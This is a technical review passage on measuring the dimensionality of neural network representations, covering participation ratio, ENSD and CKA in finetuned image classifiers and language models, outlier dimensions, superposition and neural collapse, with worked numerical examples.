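Lippl and Lindsey therefore added a second measure, the *effective number of shared dimensions* (ENSD), which Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, introduced as an extension of the participation ratio to two representations of the same inputs. It builds on a common measure of similarity, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each representation, we make the table of dot products between centred activation vectors, with one row and one column per input. CKA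 treats the two tables, K and L, as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ENSD} = \mathrm{CKA}\times\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one representation also have a large one in the other. Multiplying CKA by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios turns this similarity into a count of dimensions.

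Lippl and Lindsey illustrate the count of shared dimensions with ten uncorrelated units in one representation and five of the same units in the other. If all the units have equal variance, the participation ratios are 10 and 5. CKA is 5/√50, or about 0.71, and the geometric mean of the participation ratios is √50, or about 7.07, so their product is 5. If the five units were instead uncorrelated with all of the original ten, the product would be 0. CKA alone does not measure how many dimensions the representations share, because it would also be 0.71 if the first had a hundred units and the second had fifty of them.

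The proposed signature of nested selection is that the participation ratio falls during finetuning and the ENSD between the old and new representations is close to the new participation ratio. In the ReLU students, the ENSD and the new participation ratio were almost identical.

The ENSD can differ from the finetuned network's participation ratio even when the network inherits every direction it uses. Suppose the pretrained activity has eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, and finetuning keeps only one of these directions. The new participation ratio is 1 whichever direction remains, but the ENSD is 1.33 if that direction had variance 4 and 0.33 if it had variance 1. Giaffar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in artificial datasets that shared five directions. The ENSD was 3.1 when those directions had the most variance and 0.1 when they had the least.

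A more serious problem for the inference about features is that the signature can appear without any selection of features. If finetuning replaces ten uncorrelated inherited units of equal variance with one unit that outputs their sum, the participation ratio falls from 10 to 1 and the ENSD is exactly 1, but the network still uses all ten features. A two-class classifier could easily do something like this, because its last layer needs only one direction to separate the classes, however many features contribute to the decision.

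### Tests in image classifiers

Lippl and Lindsey looked for the signature in a ResNet-18 that they pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and finetuned to distinguish the other two, which they chose at random for each run. The participation ratio fell only when they scaled the network's weights down before finetuning, and the ENSD was then very close to the new ratio. Scaling down also improved accuracy on the two classes.

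The measurements suggest that rescaling helped because it moved the network into nested selection. The effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) makes it unlikely that the finetuned network had replaced its representation with unrelated directions. But without a teacher network's units to compare against, we cannot rule out that the network summed many inherited features, which would produce the same numbers.

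The benefit to accuracy extended beyond those 98 classes. Lippl and Lindsey also halved the weights of networks pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset before finetuning them. Accuracy improved to varying degrees for ResNet-18 on two datasets and for VGG-11 on one. They didn't try other scaling factors, and they compared these networks' accuracy, not their dimensionality.

In a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, scaling the weights either up or down before finetuning reduced accuracy. Scaling up gave higher participation ratios both before and after finetuning. Scaling down gave lower ratios, but it also reduced the ENSD substantially. A lower ratio went with better accuracy in the ResNet but worse accuracy in the transformer.

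Lippl and Lindsey propose that the transformer may already select from its inherited features at its normal weight scale, and that smaller weights make it learn new features instead. The drop in ENSD fits this explanation. However, their theory of shallow networks does not predict which scale a ResNet or a transformer needs, so almost any result could have fitted some choice of scale. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same two-part test to ResNets and reports that the strength of the signature depends on which training parameter varies.

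### Finetuning language models

Developers usually finetune language models in several stages. In *supervised finetuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, it generates its own answers, and an automatic check, such as comparison with a known solution, determines the reward.

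Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed an 8-billion-parameter model through all three stages of post-training. At each checkpoint they measured the effective rank, an entropy-based count of directions, of the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised finetuning, rose again during DPO, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

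The participation ratio may not have moved the same way as the effective rank, because it gives less weight to long tails of small eigenvalues, which Li and colleagues found in language models. Suppose that before finetuning, one direction holds 30% of the variance and 70 others hold 1% each, and that afterwards the first holds 35% and 650 others hold 0.1% each. The effective rank rises from 36 to 129, while the participation ratio falls from 10.3 to 8.1.

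Li and colleagues connect the fall during reinforcement learning to a loss of variety in the model's answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps solved more problems than its predecessor when each was allowed 16 attempts, but fewer when each was allowed 256. We would expect this if training had concentrated the model on approaches that already worked, but Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

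The fall in participation ratio also doesn't show that the model depends on fewer directions after finetuning. In a separate test on pretrained models, Li and colleagues removed directions from the activations and measured accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B normally scored 97.0%. With only its ten highest-variance directions, it scored 15.5%. With those ten removed and all the others intact, it scored 96.6%, even though the participation ratio gives those ten the most weight.

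Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and finetuned versions of five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In both versions, the effective rank followed nearly the same curve through the layers, staying level in the middle and falling sharply over roughly the last fifth. This need not contradict the rise that Li and colleagues found, because a modest change in one layer is hard to see on a curve with such a large drop. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, whereas Li and colleagues used only the final token.

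Two representations can have similar dimensionality and still differ, so Zhao and colleagues also measured CKA between the pretrained and finetuned models. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then dropped to about 0.94 at the last. If the participation ratio were 20 both before and after finetuning, a CKA of 0.94 would mean an ENSD of 18.8. The finetuned model would have inherited nearly all its dimensions, but without a fall in the ratio there would be no sign that finetuning had selected among them.

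Finetuning on a narrow task can change a language model far more than general instruction training does. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trained models to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. Similarity to the pretrained model, measured by CKA, fell to between about 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. Conclusions from general instruction training may therefore not apply to specialised tasks.

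Features can change during finetuning even when activations remain very similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after finetuning on four tasks and found cosine similarities above 0.96 throughout. It then passed the same activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The similarity between the resulting vectors was as low as 0.557.

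Part of that gap may not reflect a change in features, for two reasons. The cosine between uncentred vectors can be high just because all activations share a large mean. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from the pretrained model, so it may describe the finetuned model less accurately. Still, the result suggests that a stable cloud of activations is not enough to conclude that a network uses the same features as before.

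### Changes in activity and changes in weights

Researchers also count the dimensions of the *weight update*, the matrix of differences between a layer's weights before and after finetuning. This number differs from the dimension of the layer's activity. If the activity varies equally in ten directions, a rank-one update can amplify one of them and so lower the participation ratio. Reversing that update, which is also a rank-one change, raises the ratio again. Increasing every weight by 10% is a full-rank update if the weight matrix has full rank, but in a linear layer without biases it leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

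Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6–15% after supervised finetuning. They measured the rank of the reinforcement learning updates in four models, and the average was still more than 99% of the maximum. A matrix can easily be both sparse and full-rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, for example, has rank 1,000 even though only 0.1% of its entries are nonzero.

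The sparsity of a weight update does not predict how the network's activations will change. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu family, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues found that DPO raised the effective rank of the activations in a model from the same family.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost when the result is rounded. A weight of 0.1 therefore stays the same unless it changes by roughly 0.0004. Reinforcement learning uses small steps, so most of its changes fall below this threshold. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes the pattern more visible but does not create it, because training already tends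 to change some weights more than others.

A full-rank update can still have only a few important directions, because rank counts a tiny singular value as much as a huge one. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by keeping only the component with the largest singular value, scaling it up to the size of the whole update, and adding it to the original model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes models with these rank-one updates as reasoning virtually as well as the fully finetuned ones.

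*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only an added matrix of limited rank, called an adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained adapters of rank 16 for eight language models on mathematics problems. They computed each adapter's effective rank from its squared singular values, which gives a value between 1 and 16. The effective rank fell under reinforcement learning at all four learning rates tested. Under supervised finetuning, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but began to rise after about 25 steps at the intermediate ones.

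To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient of training at a time. Replacing the example answers with correct answers the model had written itself made little difference to the pattern. The fall at every learning rate appeared only when they subtracted the average reward for each question from the reward of each answer. If one of four answers is correct, for example, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. They explain the effect with a mathematical model in which fitting concentrates the update on a few strong directions and random noise in the training steps spreads it out. In this model, subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than the concentrating.

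The adapters became lower-dimensional under reinforcement learning, as did the activations in the model that Li and colleagues tracked. But a low-dimensional adapter can amplify a weak direction in the activations as easily as a strong one, so the change in the adapters does not by itself explain why the activations became lower-dimensional.

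## What does a low value mean in a language model?

In some language models, a layer with thousands of units has a participation ratio close to 1. This can happen because a few coordinates have huge activations, because the mean was not subtracted, or because training went wrong. A layer with such a low value may still represent many features, since the model goes on to score tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

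### Measuring the ratio in a transformer

A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps one vector for each token of a text. In every layer, an *attention* block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and a *feed-forward* block then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Researchers usually compute a layer's participation ratio from the residual vectors of many tokens from many texts.

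*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computes the participation ratio for the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 texts. It divides each ratio by K, the smaller of the number of units and the number of token vectors. This makes models of different widths harder to compare. A ratio of 35 becomes 0.035 in a layer of 1,000 units but 0.007 in a layer of 5,000, so the wider model looks more compressed even though its activity has the same dimension.

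K can also change within one model. A hundred texts cut off after 20 tokens give 2,000 vectors, so K is 2,000 in the layer of 5,000 units, and the same 35 directions give a value of 0.0175. Chakraborty and colleagues took the highest value over texts cut off at 20 to 150 tokens, which may favour the shorter texts.

One study interprets a low value as a sign of a selective, compressed representation. As evidence, it reports a test in which models continue patterns such as DYDYDY. Models with lower ratios did better, with a correlation of −0.79, and the association remained after controlling for model size. But five of the eight models belong to the Qwen family, so another property of that family could explain part of the result.

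The participation ratio also depends on how many texts are used and which ones. The ranking of the models from ten texts was almost unrelated to the ranking from 1,000. The ranking from 100 texts nearly matched the ranking from 1,000, but switching to a different collection of texts still changed the values by up to a factor of three.

### How the ratio changes with depth

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine copies of a language model with 12 layers of 768 units, changing only the random seed. In the five copies that trained successfully, the participation ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last. The same network could therefore appear low-dimensional or fairly high-dimensional, depending on the layer measured.

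The rise comes where the model writes its prediction. In the earlier layers, the blocks write in directions nearly perpendicular to those the unembedding reads. Oskin argues that this keeps attention from blurring different tokens' predictions together when it averages their vectors. To test this, he took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them 10° towards the unembedding's directions. This increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size did. When he removed the averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage.

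On average, the final prediction did not become and remain the top choice until about the ninth layer. Most of the vector at the end of the network was new content that could not be obtained by rotating the vector from a few layers earlier. The low ratio in the middle layers therefore describes the model before it has computed most of its answer.

Chakraborty and colleagues found a more extreme version of this profile. In all eight models, the middle layers had a participation ratio of about 1, the lowest possible value, and the ratio rose again in the final layers. The Qwen models also had high values in their first layers, while the Llama and Mistral models had values near 1 there.

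Chun and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 3, but they used only the last token of each sentence. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the tokens of each text, so extreme activations at the opening marker probably explain much of the difference between the results.

### Outlier dimensions

An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate of the residual stream with far larger values or variance than the rest. Suppose a layer varies equally along 200 directions, and one more coordinate has nine times as much variance as all of them together. That coordinate holds 90% of the variance and lowers the participation ratio from 200 to 1.23.

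Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found real layers like this. They recorded the vectors of nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. They also trained linear classifiers to identify each word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*). These are the results for the middle layer of five models:

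| Model | Units | Components for 90% of the variance | Accuracy, inflection | Accuracy, dictionary form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 97% | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 96% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2,051 | 97% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 2,279 | 96% | 76% |

In the first three models, one component holds at least 90% of the variance, so the 1/p² cap limits the participation ratio to 1.23. The last two models need more than 2,000 components to reach 90%. Yet the classifiers did about as well in both groups. The English data contain 7,848 dictionary forms, far too many for a linear classifier to tell apart along one direction, so the directions with little variance must carry most of this information.

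The classifiers could also learn random labels for words. In Pythia and Qwen, accuracy on random labels was only 12 or 13 percentage points lower than on dictionary forms. The classifiers may therefore have memorised individual words instead of finding a representation of *walk* that covers *walked*. But keeping thousands of words apart also takes many directions. A classifier cannot show whether the model itself uses all this information.

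Li and Subramani link the collapse to outlier dimensions. Activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, while those in the Llama model never exceeded about 40.

Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions could explain their results. On average, the coordinate with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total variance, and the top five accounted for about 19%. In the most extreme models, these shares were 17% and 31%. They clipped the top five coordinates by setting any value more than three standard deviations from the mean to the value at that limit. The participation ratios barely changed, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

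Clipping tests for some kinds of outlier better than others. If a coordinate is 100 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, clipping removes about 90% of its variance. If its values follow a wide bell curve, only about 0.3% of them lie beyond the limit, and clipping removes 0.5% of the variance. The test therefore makes it unlikely that rare, extreme values drove the ratios, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a coordinate that varies widely across all tokens. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would test for both kinds.

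The two sets of results are compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues took their main measurements from the last layer, where Qwen2.5-1.5B is not collapsed in Li and Subramani's data either. It needs nine principal components there to account for half the variance and 452 for 90%. The groups also measured different things, one the share of variance in individual coordinates and the other the share in principal components. A principal component can combine many coordinates, so it may hold far more variance than any one of them. For example, if a representation has a thousand coordinates that rise and fall together equally, each coordinate holds 0.1% of the variance and the first component holds all of it.

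The remaining disagreement is about the Llama models, whose middle layers collapsed in the measurements by Chakraborty and colleagues but not in those by Li and Subramani. This is possibly because Llama models normally receive an opening marker before the text. Li and Subramani recorded only words, so their data would not include extreme activations at the marker. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen normally receive no such marker, so the first word of a sentence may have the extreme activations instead. If so, whether a model appears collapsed can depend on whether the researcher includes one token per text.

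### A mean shared by all tokens

If nobody subtracts the mean, the direction of the average vector can dominate the ratio. Suppose the squared length of the mean is m times the total variance. The mean's direction then accounts for at least m/(1 + m) of the uncentred total, so the 1/p² cap gives

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{uncentred}} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)^2$$

The limit is 4 if m is 1 and about 1.23 if m is 9, even if the activity varies equally in a thousand directions. Such a low value does not indicate the number of features, because the mean is the same for every token and so cannot distinguish one token from another. High cosine similarity between the uncentred vectors of unrelated tokens is a warning sign of this effect. When m is 9 and the vectors have similar lengths, this similarity averages about 0.9.

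Subtracting the mean removes only the part that all tokens share. A coordinate that equals 500 for every token becomes 0. If a coordinate instead equals 500 for the first of a hundred tokens and 0 for the rest, its mean is 5, so it still equals 495 at the first token after subtraction. Chakraborty and colleagues subtracted the mean and still found ratios of about 1 in the middle layers, so a shared mean cannot explain those values.

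### Failed training

A low ratio can also mean that training went wrong. Of the eight copies of a language model in *Through the Looking Glass*, five trained successfully and three did not. Oskin distinguished them by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The successful copies had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the failed ones had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

The participation ratio, averaged over the first five layers, was 98 to 107 in the successful copies and 30 to 46 in the failed ones. In one layer, two of the failed copies had ratios of 2.2 and 1.1. Oskin computed these ratios from token averages, so they are not comparable with the ratio of about 10 in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*.

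The failed copies also looked easier to interpret. Oskin scored how well a unit's weights alone reveal which inputs activate it most strongly, and the failed copies scored 41 to 49, compared with 34 to 38 for the successful ones. This makes sense if a collapsed layer offers less variety for a unit to respond to, so that its strongest inputs are easier to guess. Someone looking for an interpretable model with few features would have picked a failed copy, so Oskin always reports the two numbers together.

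A failed model may use fewer features than a successful one, but the argument for sparse feature use is about networks that need only a few features to do the task well.

A failed model doesn't always have a low participation ratio. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, four of the nine copies failed. The ratio was between 1 and 5 in the early layers of one failed copy and stayed near 3 in another, but in a third it rose above 130 in the middle of the network, far higher than in any successful copy at that depth. An unusually low or high ratio is a reason to check how well the model predicts text.

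### Changing the ratio on purpose

Language models of similar quality can have very different participation ratios. Oskin added a training penalty that pushed every layer to point towards the final prediction. Six of the fifteen runs produced usable models. These had an average perplexity of 19.5, compared with 19.2 for models trained without the penalty, and did about as well on two language tests. But in the part of the network before the prediction appears, their participation ratio was about 14, compared with about 25 without the penalty.

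The penalty lowered the participation ratio without making the computation simpler. In a copy of the model without the penalty, the feed-forward blocks together added about 255 to the score of the predicted token. With the penalty, they added 9,103 on average, and attention cancelled most of that by subtracting 8,113.

Oskin also raised the ratio. He trained models to keep their early layers perpendicular to the unembedding's directions and their later layers aligned with those directions. Six of eight runs collapsed, because discarding dimensions was the easiest way to satisfy the requirement. When he inserted a fixed rotation between the two halves of the network, seven of eight runs succeeded, matching ordinary copies in quality while having about twice their ratio. Good models in these experiments had ratios of roughly 14, 25 and 50, so the ratio by itself is a poor guide to how much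 a model has learned.

If the middle layers of a standard transformer vary in few directions, they may need fewer units. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes and found that models with wide early and late layers and a narrow middle worked best. They had expected the opposite shape to work best. In their 2-billion-parameter version, the width shrinks to about 480 units three quarters of the way through, compared with 1,600 units in every layer of a standard model. Coordinates that a narrow layer doesn't use bypass it unchanged and return in later layers.

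At every size tested, the narrow-waisted models had lower prediction error than standard models with the same number of parameters. Wu and colleagues estimate from the trend across sizes that the design could match the standard 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less computation. These results are evidence that a standard transformer has more width in the middle than it can use well. They are weaker evidence about features, because the narrowest layer still has hundreds of units and the bypass preserves information for later layers.

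Wu and colleagues also report that the design reduces the collapse of representations in the middle layers. However, they apply the participation-ratio formula to the energy of each coordinate (typically its mean squared activation) instead of the eigenvalues, so their measure counts active coordinates rather than directions of variation. If a thousand units rise and fall together equally, their measure gives 1,000, while the ordinary participation ratio is 1.

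For centred data, the energy version is never lower than the ordinary one, because its denominator leaves out the covariances between units. It can rise while the ordinary ratio stays the same, for example if a rotation spreads one large coordinate over many. The reported improvement may therefore come from spreading energy over more coordinates, with no increase in the number of directions.

### What to look for beside a reported value

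A low ratio in a language model is much easier to interpret if the paper also gives:

- the values for all layers, since a single layer may sit in a dip or on a peak;
- the tokens included, and the result with and without the first token of each text;
- whether the mean was subtracted, and whether the ratio was divided by the width of the layer;
- the number of texts and tokens, and the result for a second collection of texts;
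- the model's perplexity or accuracy, and the ratios of several training runs;
- the variance share of the largest component, and the ratio of what remains without it.

The last item shows whether one component is hiding many others. If the largest component has share p, the ratio of the rest is

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} - p^2}$$

In the example with one outlier and 200 equal directions, p is 0.9 and 1/PR is 0.81005, so the formula gives a participation ratio of 200 for the remaining directions. If a paper rounds the overall ratio to 1.23, the formula gives about 3. Readers usually cannot recover this second ratio from published figures, so researchers need to report it.

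## When can a network use many features and still score low?

A network that uses many features can still have a low participation ratio because the features share directions, because a few of them hold most of the variance, or because a classifier's last layer retains little more than the class label. (An outlier dimension in a language model also lowers the ratio, whether or not it carries a feature.)

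### More features than dimensions

A layer of m units can represent more than m features if the features' directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a small network that compresses n numbers into m hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each number is the value of one feature, and is often zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the hidden activity is the sum of xᵢwᵢ over all features. To estimate xᵢ, the network takes the dot product of the hidden activity with wᵢ, adds a constant and applies a ReLU.

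Suppose two features share a single hidden unit, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, with value 0.6, the hidden unit's activation is 0.6. Its dot products with the two directions are 0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU turns −0.6 into 0, so both estimates are correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. If each is independently active on 10% of inputs, this happens on 1% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the second estimate would be wrong whenever the first feature was active. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has hidden units.

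*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a ReLU network on five features with two hidden units. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. If the features have equal variance and their directions have equal length, the participation ratio of the hidden activity is exactly 2 in all three cases.

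We can work out the ratio for any number of features. Take n independent features with variance σ² and directions of length 1. The trace of the covariance matrix is nσ². Its squared entries add up to σ⁴ times the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself. The n self-pairs contribute 1 each. Two random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, so the other n(n − 1) pairs contribute about n(n − 1)/m in total. Therefore

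$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{n^2}{n + n(n-1)/m} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)/m}$$

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 400 features and 30 hidden units. If a network represents all 400 features in random directions, the participation ratio is about 28. With 4,000 features, it would be 29.8. Once there are many more features than units, the ratio measures the width of the layer and hardly depends on the number of features.

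Training can also make the directions overlap less than random ones. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the fact that the mean squared cosine between n directions of equal length is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). Substituting this minimum for 1/m in the derivation gives a participation ratio of exactly m.

Guo and colleagues count features with the participation ratio formula, but they apply it to the squared lengths of the feature directions instead of the covariance eigenvalues. A feature the network ignores has a direction of almost zero length, so it adds almost nothing to the count. The count is k when k features have directions of equal length and the rest have zero length. The following table compares the two uses of the formula in a layer of 30 units.

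| Features represented | PR of activity, random directions | PR of activity, least overlap | Formula applied to squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 30 | 100 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 30 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 29.8 | 30 | 4,000 |

The participation ratio of the activity can even be higher for a network with fewer features. A network with 30 features in perpendicular directions scores 30, slightly more than one with 4,000 features in random directions.

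Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on an average input. The networks always represented more features than they had hidden units. Narrow networks dropped some features, while wide ones represented all 10,000. Dropping a feature causes the same error at any width, but the interference from keeping it shrinks as the layer gets wider, so above some width, keeping every feature gives the lowest error. That width is roughly proportional to 50 × ln(10,000/50), or 265, which is far below 10,000.

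This count requires knowing the direction of every feature. Guo and colleagues know the directions because they chose the features, but in a language model, researchers are still trying to find them. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies eigenvalues in more detail, but its method also requires these directions. In one of its examples, a three-dimensional layer represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite directions along a third axis. If the five features are independent and have equal variance, the eigenvalues are proportional to 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and the participation ratio is 2.94. Because networks with similar eigenvalues can arrange their features very differently, Ivanov and colleagues also calculate how each feature's squared length is divided among the eigenvectors.

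In all these examples the ratio is close to the width of the layer, so it is low only compared with the number of features. Correlated features can also bring it far below the width, as with the sixty cat features that gave a ratio of 3.81.

Sharing directions also does less harm when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the correct estimate instead of disturbing it. For example, a text that mentions snow is more likely than usual to mention ice, so if the two directions overlap, activity for snow raises the estimate for ice in texts where ice is likely. The paper reports that a few principal components often capture most of the covariance of features in real data, including text. A network trained on such data could represent many features in a few directions, though it may lose some of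 the differences between them. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on pairs of features that were always active together, it represented both features in each pair if they were rare, but only their sum if they were common.

### Features with unequal variance

Even features with perpendicular directions can give a low ratio. If one of ten independent features accounts for half of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the squared shares add up to 0.278 and the ratio is 3.6. This matters because the feature with the most variance may not be the most important one to the network.

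In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this with features that were equally important by design. They trained a four-layer network to give two answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer repeated one input. The hard answer was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to give both answers perfectly on new inputs.

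Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The easy feature has only two values, so all the variance it explains lies along the line between the average activation vectors for those two values. The largest principal component must therefore account for more than half of the variance, so the participation ratio is below 4 whatever else the layer represents.

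Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, for example, it can check that at least one is 1 but not both, or it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The hidden units carry these intermediate results, and the final answer explains only part of their variance. To include the rest, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all combinations of the relevant inputs explained together. With this change alone, a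 large gap remained when the network learned both features at the same time, but the gap disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. If a feature shifts the activity by a fixed amount whenever it is present, the variance it produces is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of inputs that contain it. For the same shift, a feature present in 10% of inputs produces 36% as much variance as one present in half of them.

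A feature with a tenth of the variance of the strongest features adds little to the participation ratio. If a layer has five easy features and five hard ones, all in perpendicular directions, and each hard feature has a tenth of the variance of an easy one, the ratio is 6.0. The five easy features alone would give 5, so the five hard ones together add only one.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features. They took the difference between the average activation vectors for a feature's two values, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. This reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input, and changed the other answer only when the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as expected if its two values are closer together.

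Lampinen and colleagues also kept only the largest principal components. With two components, the network gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than guesses until at least four were kept. Since the participation ratio is below 4, a researcher who kept only that many components could easily discard the hard feature. When they removed the largest components instead, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that removing the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B barely reduced its accuracy.

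Hard features don't always have less variance than easy ones, so we cannot correct the ratio by assuming they do. In an experiment with pictures of single objects, networks without *residual connections* (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) represented colour most strongly, and colour was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have these connections, also learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. With some optimizers, randomly switching off units during training eventually gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one.

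### When the labels set the number

The last hidden layer of a classifier needs to distinguish the classes, but it doesn't need to preserve the features that distinguish them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described an extreme form of this, which they called *neural collapse*. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer activations for each class converge towards a single point, and these points become equally far apart.

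Consider a layer that has collapsed completely, with C classes that are equally common. After centring, all activation vectors have the same length, so the participation ratio is one divided by the mean squared cosine between pairs of inputs. Two inputs belong to the same class with probability 1/C, in which case their cosine is 1. Otherwise it is −1/(C − 1). The mean squared cosine is therefore

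$$\frac{1}{C} + \frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{(C-1)^2} = \frac{1}{C-1}$$

and the participation ratio is exactly C − 1. It is 1 for a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, whether the network decides by the shape of the ears alone or combines fifty features. With ten classes it is 9, and with a hundred it is 99.

The mix of test images also affects the ratio. If half of the images come from one of the ten classes and the rest are spread equally over the other nine, the ratio falls from 9 to 5.1, although the network has not changed.

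Real classifiers may remain far from complete collapse, which would give a participation ratio of 99 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and 9 for the ten of CIFAR-10. Farrell's networks did not have a significantly higher participation ratio on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so at least some of them had not collapsed completely.

The number of possible answers can affect the participation ratio of a layer near the output even without collapse. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer several questions about English sentences. Just before the output, which noun played a certain role explained much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. The tone of a sentence, which had three possible values, also explained more than its tense, which had two. They suggest this is because each possible answer has its own output unit. The ratio in such a layer therefore partly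 reflects how the researchers defined the task.

An earlier layer is a better place to look for the features behind a classifier's decision. But even there, features may share directions or have very different variances.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is the main tool for finding features in superposition when nobody knows their directions. It has a dictionary of directions in the layer's activation space, with more directions than the layer has units. It reconstructs each activation vector by adding up a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. A common training method minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps the number of active directions small.

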